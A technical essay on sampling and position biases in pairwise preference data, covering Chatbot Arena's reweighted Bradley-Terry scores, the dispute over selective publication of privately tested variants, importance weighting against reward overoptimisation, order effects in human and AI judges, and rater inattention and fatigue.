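| Ratio of A–B, B–C and A–C comparisons | Fitted gap, A to C | Predicted share for A over B | Predicted share for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.27 | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.04 | 50.5% | 51.0% |
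| 1 : 1 : 10, weighted | 0.27 | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 0.81 | 60.0% | 69.2% |

If raters never see A and C together, the fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that A wins comfortably, though people would split evenly between the two. Weighting can't correct this error because the data contain no comparisons of A and C to weight. This violates positivity, the requirement that every pair have some chance of being shown, so the prediction comes from applying the model's formula to other pairs, and here the formula is wrong.

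The weighted gap of 0.27 predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, which is further from the real tie than the 51% predicted by the unweighted gap of 0.04. Weighting only ensures that the compromise reflects a mix of pairs the analyst chose, instead of the mix in the log. Giving every pair of models equal weight is a natural choice for a leaderboard, but a reward model must score whatever the language model writes during training.

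### Chatbot Arena's estimator

Chatbot Arena's 2024 method is the clearest use of IPS with known propensities in preference data. Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. Let A_t be the pair of models at vote t, and let H_t be 1 if the visitor prefers the second model and 0 if the visitor prefers the first. P_t(a) is the probability that the software picks pair a at that point. After T votes, the estimated win rate for pair a is

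(1/T) Σ H_t · 1{A_t = a} / P_t(a)

where 1{A_t = a} equals 1 if the visitor saw pair a and 0 otherwise. Doing this for every pair fills in a table of win rates, the "win matrix". If the software picks a pair 2% of the time, for example, each vote on that pair counts 50 times.

The probabilities can change as votes come in, because the software sets P_t before visitor t votes. Given everything that happened earlier, each term's expected value is still the true win rate. Ignorability, which researchers have to assume for film ratings, holds by design for the choice of models.

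To turn votes into scores, Chiang and colleagues choose the scores that minimise a weighted Bradley-Terry loss:

Σ loss(H_t, predicted share) / P(A_t)

This aims to estimate the scores that would best fit a log in which every pair appeared equally often. The scores then no longer depend on which match-ups the site favoured, even if the Bradley-Terry model fails to fit some pairs.

Their confidence intervals also require every pair of models to keep some minimum probability of being shown, P_t(a) > ε > 0. A rule that stopped showing a pair once its result looked settled would break this condition. Even without such a rule, fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so each pair has a probability of only 0.08% under uniform sampling, and adaptive sampling pushes some pairs well below that.

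According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has weighted battles (its word for comparisons) inversely to how often they appear since July 2025. This widened the confidence intervals, which produced more ties in the ranking. LMArena released the code, including the reweighting, in its *Arena-Rank* announcement.

Weights based on observed frequencies can work at least as well as weights based on designed probabilities. In the film-rating experiments, estimated propensities sometimes did better than the true ones. Outsiders also have only the frequencies to work with, since the public vote releases don't include the designed probabilities. Designed probabilities can also differ from the realised ones, as they do for pairings on SEAL Showdown, another leaderboard.

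Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes the sampling of public models as typically uniform, with adjustments. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives the example of showing new and leading models more often. Both versions state that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". That claim is too strong, because some pairs have a propensity of zero. For example, a model that Arena retired in 2024 was never compared with one that appeared in 2026, so their relative scores depend entirely on chains of comparisons through other models, as in the last row of the table above.

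Weighting the pairs also doesn't correct for a change in what people ask. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles, and since May it has counted those votes. The new votes come from longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and they favour models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for this advantage to its Bradley-Terry fit because the advantage affects how people judge the responses, not only which pairs appear.

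### Votes between near-copies

The mix of pairs matters more on a real log when the Bradley-Terry model fits it poorly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the fit on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Bradley-Terry gives each model a single score, so the odds of A beating B and of B beating C determine the odds of A beating C. They compared these implied odds with the actual votes. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply 60.3%.

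Bakshi and colleagues measured the pattern by multiplying the score gap by a factor k, set to 1 for unrelated models. They estimated k at 1.37 for two versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% win rate into 57%, and a predicted 70% into 76%.

A likely reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters decide on the few details that differ. When the models are unrelated, voters' tastes on many other matters add noise and bring the vote closer to an even split. If ρ is the correlation between the noise in two models' appeal, and is zero for unrelated models, then k is approximately 1/√(1 − ρ). A factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

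The site's choice of pairs could have produced the same pattern, because it often pairs a new model with its predecessor in the weeks after launch. The multiplier barely changed (1.36) when Bakshi and colleagues gave each model a separate score for every week, and it rose to 1.64 when they dropped each model's first four weeks. The treatment of ties makes more difference. The main analysis leaves them out, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the multiplier for versions to 1.19. A newer log shows an effect in the same direction, but it has only a thirteenth as many votes, too few to establish the size of the effect.

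Correcting for related models barely changes the ranking. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and the correction moves no model by more than 8 points on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Relatedness matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate their win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many were collected.

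The finding may carry over to reward models, because two responses from one language model are also near-copies. In a public dataset of human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. They treat it as a hypothesis. If it is right, reward gaps from a mix of same-model and cross-model pairs depend partly on the proportion of each.

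### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Chatbot Arena of favouring a few large companies. They analysed data on two million battles and 243 models. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Part of the accusation is that Arena shows some companies' models more often than others. Between January and March 2025, the most-shown Google and OpenAI models each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the most-shown model from Reka, a small start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. Companies whose models appear in more battles also get more conversations to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

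Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gives users a better experience. It objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result doesn't establish a gain on the live site. Arena also disputed the share of battles that went to open models, putting it at 40.9% instead of about 9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose developers publish only the trained parameters, for a total of 38.6%.

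The more serious charge concerns private testing. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased variants from Meta on the site shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the one with the highest score will tend to publish a score inflated by chance, because even if all the variants are equally good, the highest of several noisy scores is on average above the true value.

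The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary width, which determines the result. It also argues that the simulation fails to separate picking a variant that really is better, which a good leaderboard should help a company do, from picking one that scored higher by chance.

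Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to the live site twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap. The 17-point gap is about what chance would produce, but selective publication turns this kind of chance variation into inflated scores. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical submissions would on average score two standard errors too high, or about 22 points. With more votes per variant, the inflation falls towards Arena's figure of 11 points. The inflation is therefore probably well below 100 points, but even 11 points can be enough to change places near the top of a crowded ranking.

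Unequal sampling and selective publication need different remedies. If Arena shows one model ten times as often as another, it knows the sampling probabilities and can correct for them by weighting the votes. If a company publishes only the best-scoring of 27 variants, the selection depends on the votes themselves. The published score would be too high even if every pair had appeared equally often, and reweighting that variant's votes would not remove the luck that helped it score highest.

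The remedy is either to publish every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, or to collect new votes after a variant is chosen. Suppose a variant has gained 11 points by luck over 3,000 votes. After another 3,000 votes, a score based on all 6,000 would still be about 5.5 points too high, while one based only on the new votes would have no such bias. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena still lets a company test several variants and reports the results of unreleased ones only to that company.

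### Responses that raters never saw

Training a language model against a reward model also selects responses by a noisy score, on a much larger scale. The reward can keep rising while the quality people would see stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Ackermann and colleagues treat this as a problem of selection. Raters compared responses from the starting model, π₁, but after some training the current model, πᵢ, writes different ones. They assume the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. The reward model that best fits preferences over π₁'s responses is then generally not the one that best fits preferences over πᵢ's, and collecting more comparisons of π₁'s responses doesn't fix this. If the reward model could represent preferences exactly, the change in responses would matter less, for the same reason that the choice of pairs adds no bias under a correct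 Bradley-Terry model.

Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. For a response y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly that text. The weight of a comparison is

w = [πᵢ(chosen | x) · πᵢ(rejected | x)] / [π₁(chosen | x) · π₁(rejected | x)]

If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. The probability that a rater prefers one response to the other is the same whichever model wrote the pair, so it cancels out of the formula. This is IPS, except that the target is the pairs the current model would produce.

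Positivity technically holds because a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so no weight requires dividing by zero. But a response with a probability of one in 10⁴⁰ will not appear in a log of 100,000 comparisons, so the reward model gets no training data on it.

The weights become more extreme as responses get longer. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. The weight for a pair of 100-token responses is therefore a product of 200 ratios. If the current model makes every token 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If every token is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

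Real ratios go up for some tokens and down for others, but their product still varies enormously. If the logarithm of each ratio independently follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 34. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The part of the bound that depends directly on the number of comparisons shrinks only with the square root of that number, so offsetting a tenfold larger weight in that part takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

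They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014 and a weight of one millionth into 0.986. They also compare the current model with a mixture of itself and the starting model, rather than with the starting model alone, which shrinks large weights further. The resulting method is very close to ordinary unweighted training.

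The method retrains the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, because retraining it after every update would take too many resources. Each time it does so, it also resets the penalty for drifting, to keep the language model near its latest version instead of the starting model.

Correction raised win rates in experiments where a larger reward model stood in for the human raters and also judged the final responses. When summarising online posts, a language model with one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after two rounds of correction. A model with 6.9 billion parameters improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gains were smaller on chatbot prompts, for example from 66.1% to 69.5% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the AI model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and final judgements instead, the win rate on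 summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is much less clear that the weights deserve the credit. Ackermann and colleagues also ran versions of the summarising experiment with only some of the changes:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with parts of the optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the drift penalty reset | 67.5% |
| Full method, one correction | 68.6% |
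| Full method, two corrections | 71.7% |

Resetting the drift penalty while keeping the original reward model gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The retrained reward models add one to four points. Each row is a single run, and in the main experiments the standard deviation across repeated runs was about two to three points, so the extra gain could be partly luck. Stronger weights did not clearly help either. When the team raised the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate went from 74.3% to 72.2%, with no steady trend in between. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining.

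Other researchers have applied the same kind of weighting to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reduce overoptimisation. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to handle differences between training and deployment conditions.

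All such weights require the probability the original model gave each logged response. A team that generated the responses with its own model can compute these probabilities. Someone who downloads Arena's votes usually can't, because many of the responses come from commercial models whose owners don't publish the probabilities. The alternative is to draw new pairs of responses from the current model and pay people to compare them. Ackermann and colleagues reject this as slow and expensive, but it lets raters judge the new responses, which no weighting of old comparisons can do.

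## The order in which two responses are shown

Position bias can favour either the first or the second response. Raters who skim the second tend to favour the first, but raters may also remember best what they read last, which favours the second.

### An order term for the Bradley-Terry model

In 1977 the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover such effects. In its simplest form, the extension adds a constant b to the score gap:

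P(first chosen) = σ(r(first) − r(second) + b)

A positive b favours the first response, and a negative b the second. The constant is in the same units as the reward, so when b is 1, being shown first helps a response as much as one extra point of reward. If two responses are equally good, the first wins 55% of the time when b is 0.2 and 73% when b is 1.

The same b has more effect when the two responses are closely matched. With b = 1, being shown first raises a response's win rate from 50% to 73% if the two are equal, but only from 95% to 98% if it is already three points ahead.

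Some interfaces also let raters declare a tie. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, combine the order term with an earlier rule of Davidson's for ties. If v is e raised to the power of a response's score, the three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

first wins : second wins : tie = v₁e^b : v₂ : ν√(v₁v₂e^b)

where ν sets how readily raters call a tie. Among the comparisons that have a winner, this reduces to the simpler formula.

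### Human raters

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's raters compared two responses per task, labelled Response 1 and Response 2. They preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, and judged the two equal in the rest. Raters had a preference in about 7,100 tasks, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

If order explained the whole gap and the two responses were equally good in every task, b would be log(36.5 / 41.6), or −0.13. If one response were two points ahead in half of the pairs, b would have to be about −0.18 to produce the same gap, because order has less effect on those pairs.

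But order may not explain any of this preference for the second response. The raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 had the higher score in 39.3% of the tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the later response made a stronger impression. The helpfulness scores can't show which explanation is right, because the same raters gave them after seeing the same two responses, so an order effect could have raised the second response's scores too. In the coding part of NVIDIA's later dataset, raters slightly favoured the first response, and the effects of order and quality are just as hard to separate there.

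Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, avoided this problem by randomising the order. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick the most correct answer to questions from a forum for English learners, and shuffled the human-written answers separately for each worker. When the page listed two answers, workers chose the second one more often (p < 10⁻⁶). On a simple test of proportions, a p-value that low from about 900 choices means that workers chose the second answer at least 58% of the time, which puts b at −0.3 or lower.

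In a second version of the experiment, the page showed a vote count beside each answer and put the answer with the higher count on top. The counts were random numbers, but the top answer now won 58% of the time. Place and count together had the same effect as a b of about +0.3. The questions and the type of worker were the same in both versions, so a value of b measured on one interface may not hold on another, and even its sign can change.

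Burghardt and colleagues also studied a change in how Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, ordered answers with equal vote scores. The sites listed them from oldest to newest until August 2009 and in random order after that. On Stack Overflow, the largest site, the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it came first than when the order was random.

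That figure is a relative increase, measured on pages with many answers. With 15 answers on the page, the older answer's share rose from around 35% to around 45%. The advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers, so the figure is a poor guide to a page with only two. A before-and-after comparison can also include the effects of other changes to a site, although the conclusions held when the analysis covered only the six months on either side.

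Few studies from 2025 or 2026 randomised the order in which people saw two chatbot answers and then reported how often the answer in each position won. Ghafouri and colleagues note that testing whether order changes a person's judgement requires randomised presentation, and that widely used datasets rarely ask the same person to judge a response twice.

The best recent evidence comes from Ai and colleagues, who studied where to put advertisements in chatbot answers. Their raters, who were students and researchers, compared two copies of the same answer with the same advertisement in different places, and the software randomised which copy appeared on the left. The raters made 1,548 comparisons with the advertisement marked as sponsored and 1,548 with it unmarked. Excluding ties, they picked the left copy 50.8% of the time when the advertisement was marked and 50.9% when it was unmarked. For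 overall preference, the fitted b was +0.070 and +0.056 respectively, neither distinguishable from zero.

The standard error of each estimate must be at least 0.05, so a small preference for the left version remains possible. A preference for the second version as large as −0.13 would be hard to reconcile with these results. This makes it a little more likely that quality explains part of the gap in HelpSteer2. However, the raters in the advertising study compared short, nearly identical texts and had to show they had noticed where the advertisement was. Raters may behave differently when they read two long and very different answers.

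Figures from two other recent papers may not measure position bias. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues collected human judgements of response pairs in seven languages. Excluding ties, raters preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. If this were entirely due to order, b would be between 0.3 and 0.6. That estimate is valid only if the responses were randomly labelled A and B, because a stronger model that was usually A would produce the same result. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, the correct answer came second in most of the items that people saw, so how often they chose the second answer depends partly on how often they were right.

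An even split can be just as misleading. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time, with positions randomised. If the positions were randomised after people voted, the split would be even no matter how strongly the original order had influenced them.

### How many comparisons a test needs

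To detect a small order effect, a team needs a lot of data. Suppose the first response really wins 52.5% of the time between equals, which corresponds to a b of 0.10. For an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons must be about

n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · 0.499) / 0.025]² ≈ 3,100

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The standard deviation of a single choice is 0.5 when the true share is 50% and 0.499 when it is 52.5%. Ties don't count towards the total, so with a tie rate of 22%, as in HelpSteer2, the team would need about 4,000 comparisons. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many.

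By the same formula, the smallest shift that 1,548 comparisons can detect is 3.6 points, or more if some are ties. The advertising study could therefore easily have missed a b of 0.10.

### AI raters

Position bias is much easier to measure in AI raters, because a researcher can run the same comparison in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues did this with twelve AI raters. On average, the raters chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%.

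Weaker models account for most of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first slot both times in 45.7% of comparisons. GPT-5 did so in 1.0% and chose the second slot both times in 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost no average preference for either slot.

Newer models can still have a strong bias when the responses are very similar. On the advertising comparisons, Ai and colleagues estimated a b of about −0.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than ten times the size of the human estimate. Most of the eight judges favoured the second version, but Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first.

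GPT-5.4 had a b close to zero, but it gave different verdicts in the two orders in 21% of cases with marked advertisements and 28% with unmarked ones. An average near zero can result from preferring the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, or from randomness. A team that uses AI judges should therefore check both the average preference and how often the verdict changes between orders.

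### What a reward model learns from these labels

If the software puts either response first at random, position favours each of them half of the time. The two effects almost cancel, but not completely. Take a response A that is truly one point better than B:

| b | A wins when first | A wins when second | A wins overall | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
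| 0.2 | 76.9% | 69.0% | 72.9% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

Coming first raises A's win rate by less than coming second lowers it, because A is already ahead and the logistic curve flattens towards 100%. The average therefore falls below 73%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit underestimates the gap. With b at the size suggested by HelpSteer2, the estimated gap is only 0.4% too small. With a b of magnitude 0.9, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is about 17% too small.

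Shrinking every reward gap by the same proportion does little harm. The ranking of the responses doesn't change. If all rewards are 20% too small, the effect on training is the same as raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model by 25%, and a team that tunes this penalty would compensate for the shrinkage without knowing it. The labels do become noisier, so with b = 1 it takes roughly 50% more comparisons to establish that A is better.

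Uneven shrinking is more serious, because it can create differences that don't exist. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) has an example in which AI models chose between product descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B picked the model-written description 63% of the time when the text was its own, about 20 points less often than when another model had written it. Position explains this apparent bias against its own text. It decided 72% of the choices involving that text and only 26% of the others, which pulled the rate for its own text much closer to 50%. Among descriptions on which the model made the same choice in both orders, the difference was only 2 points, and in the opposite direction.

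The error is largest when the order of the responses is correlated with their source. Suppose a team always shows its current model's response first and a competitor's second, and raters favour the second response by 0.13. The fitted gap between the two models then shifts towards the competitor by the full 0.13. If the competitor comes second only 80% of the time, the shift is about 0.08, because the comparisons in the other order cancel part of it.

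A standard reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot learn the rule "prefer the second response". If the order is random, the bias only adds noise and shrinks the differences between the model's scores. If responses from one source usually come second, the model can instead learn to reward features typical of that source's writing, such as a common opening phrase or frequent lists. Training would then push the language model towards that style.

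Reward models respond to such marks. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how typical each text was of a particular language model compared with other models. This typicality was correlated with the reward for all five reward models they tested. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The study doesn't trace these correlations to display order. The "position bias" it reports in reward models is a different problem, involving the order of answer options inside a single text.

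A model that reads both responses together can learn directly to favour one position. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes such a model, trained on Anthropic's public comparisons. The part of its score that depended on order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part that depended on content. An earlier version of the work reported a test accuracy of 95.2%, but the test always put the preferred response first. With random order, accuracy on the training data never rose above about 70%.

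Engineers often train such models on an extra copy of each comparison with the responses and the label swapped. This keeps the model from learning to favor one position, but it doesn't correct the rater's bias. If a rater chose a response because it came second, the swapped copy still records that response as the winner.

### Why inverse propensity scoring does not fit

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects for cases missing from a log. Here no cases are missing, because the rater saw both responses and labeled the pair. IPS therefore gives every label the same weight, so if 53% of raters choose the second of two equally good responses, the weighted share is still 53%.

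Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its propensity, here the probability that the software shows the pair in that order, makes the two orders count equally. If a competitor's response comes second in 80% of comparisons, those comparisons get a weight of 1.25 and the rest get a weight of 5. This removes the competitor's extra credit, but it doesn't correct the individual labels, so the result is what random order would have given, including the shrinkage. If the competitor always comes second, the other order has a propensity of zero, and there are no comparisons in that order to weight.

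### Random order, both orders and a fitted intercept

Randomising the order takes almost no effort and prevents the worst error, which is crediting a source for its place on the screen. The software has to randomise the order separately for each comparison. Randomising doesn't remove the shrinkage, so it is enough for human raters if b is as small as the advertising study suggests, but not for an AI judge with a b near 1.

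Collecting judgements in both orders allows a full correction if the team converts the win share from each order to a gap before averaging. With b = 1, response A in the table wins 88% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second. These shares convert to gaps of 2 and 0, which average to the true gap of 1. Averaging the shares first gives 69%, which again converts to a gap of 0.80.

Teams rarely have enough labels on one pair to estimate those shares. With a single judgement in each order, they often count a disagreement as a tie, which brings the shrinkage back. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which measured AI models' preferences this way, notes that counting disagreements as ties pulls a position-sensitive model's scores towards 50% and widens their confidence intervals.

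Others drop the pairs on which the two judgements disagree. If the true gap is Δ and the judgements are independent, the odds that a surviving pair favours A are

e^(Δ + b) · e^(Δ − b) = e^(2Δ)

The order term cancels, whatever its size, but the learned gap is twice the true one. Keeping only pairs on which several raters agree exaggerates the gap in the same way. Halving the scores would correct this, but only if the judgements are independent. A person who sees the same pair twice may remember the first verdict and repeat it, so the two orders should go to different people. Judging both orders doubles the number of judgements per pair, and the money might be better spent on new pairs.

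The cheapest full correction is to record the order and fit b along with the reward model. This adds one parameter, known as an intercept, to the loss. When the first response wins, the loss is

−log σ(r(first) − r(second) + b)

and when the second wins, it is −log σ(r(second) − r(first) − b). After training, the engineer discards b and keeps the scores. If b is the same for every comparison, this removes both the shrinkage and any credit due to order.

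The intercept b can't be estimated if the log doesn't record which response came first, as when a dataset labels the two only as "chosen" and "rejected". It also can't be estimated if one source always comes second, because the data then determine only the sum of that source's true advantage and the order effect. An 80–20 split in which source comes first is enough to separate the two, but 1,000 comparisons split this way give only as much information about the source's advantage as 640 split evenly.

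A single intercept is also too simple if b varies, and some evidence suggests that b depends on how close the responses are in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 150,000 judgements by 15 AI models and found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the responses and only weakly on their length. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), order also influenced AI models most when they had no strong preference between the options.

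But a constant b would also affect choices most when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, so these findings don't prove that b itself changes. To test whether it does, an analyst would have to fit separate intercepts for close and clear pairs, sorted by a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same labels.

If b varies, a single intercept corrects some pairs too much and others too little. Suppose b is −0.4 on close pairs and zero on clear ones, and the fitted value is −0.2. A competitor that is shown second 80% of the time would score about 0.12 points too high on close pairs and about 0.12 too low on clear ones. With random order, both errors would be close to zero, so the intercept works best when the order is also randomised.

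Response length could affect order bias more in people than in AI judges, because people get tired of reading. Suppose raters read two short answers carefully, so that b is 0.2, but barely look at the second of two long ones, so that b is 1.5. Under random order, a reward model would learn a true gap of one point as 0.99 for short answers and 0.62 for long ones. Training would then improve long answers less than it should. Letting b depend on the combined length of the two responses would correct this, if raters read enough of the second response for their choices to reflect its quality.

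## Raters who read carelessly, tire or guess

Raters often read only part of the responses they compare. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read while choosing between two responses. On average, they read 55% of a response and 59% of the prompt. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more towards the end. They skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose.

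The researchers suspect that raters recognise a poor response early and stop reading, in which case partial reading does little harm. But a rater who stops halfway may also reject a response without seeing its best part. Records of what raters read can't distinguish these cases alone. An experiment could do so by putting a serious error in the last paragraph of some responses and checking whether raters notice.

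Gaze and mouse records in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) show that people paid most attention to the early part of a response. They read the left response faster than the right one when the two were shown side by side.

Lambert uses "prefix bias" for cases where the beginning of a response has too much influence on the preference. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tests something else. It compares reward models' scores for responses that are identical except for an added opening phrase, such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man". One model, trained on legal advice from Reddit, scored the "woman" version higher about 90% of the time. This is a bias in reward models, and it doesn't show that human raters read only the beginning.

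### Reading time and fatigue

Careful comparison takes time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult question. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing a single chatbot answer, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. A second group, who had first answered the chatbot's clarifying questions, spent less time, and they took no longer to review answers that broke one of the task's requirements than answers that met them all.

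But speed is a poor test of care. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of 500-word stories on six criteria, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. To finish in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read more than 550 words a minute, about twice a typical speed, even if the ratings themselves took no time. The researchers kept the fastest rater, a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, partly because dropping this person changed the win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

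That check can miss a rater who guesses. If nine careful raters prefer one kind of story 65% of the time and a tenth rater guesses at random, the pooled figure is 63.5%. Dropping the guesser would raise it by only 1.5 points, which is within the range the researchers saw.

Evidence on fatigue comes mostly from tasks other than preference rating. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Over time, their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Two of the three accounted for most of the long runs, and agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. But a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs. Three equally common labels in random order give an average run of 1.5, and if one label's share rises to 60%, the average becomes 1.8 without any fatigue.

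Survey evidence on fatigue is mixed. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* asked people to choose between pairs of options up to 30 times and found a small but detectable loss of quality. Dahyeon Jeong and colleagues randomised the order of questions in interviews lasting two to three hours, and found that an extra hour made people 10% to 64% more likely to skip a question. Professional raters may compare responses all day for weeks, far longer than either study covers. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on preferences as an open question.

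### Agreement between raters, and with oneself

Agreement between raters is the usual measure of label quality. *Secrets of RLHF* (Wang et al.) cites two figures from 2022. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6%. The answers being compared came from much weaker models than today's, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

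Even then, they didn't prove that raters were careless. The Bradley-Terry model itself predicts disagreement between people who read every word. If 75.5% of careful raters prefer the better response in every pair, two of them will agree with probability

0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63

which is the Anthropic figure. A share of 84% gives OpenAI's.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how well raters agree under favourable conditions. They recruited four computer science students with a strong interest in the subject, gave them unlimited time, and asked them to judge the thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style of answers to open-ended questions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

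Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

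With only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, that difference could be due to chance. The 68.0% consistency rate counts people who called the pair a tie the second time as inconsistent, so the other 32% didn't necessarily all reverse their choice. In the main study, the team excluded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. It later tested its reward model only on strong preferences.

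Political scientists have much larger samples. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published studies in which people chose between two profiles, such as hypothetical candidates or housing developments. After five choices, the survey showed the first pair again with the sides switched. People chose the same profile 73% to 81% of the time, though only moments had passed. The team had excluded people who failed an attention check, and it found little evidence that inattention explained the remaining inconsistency. Across all the surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeated question.

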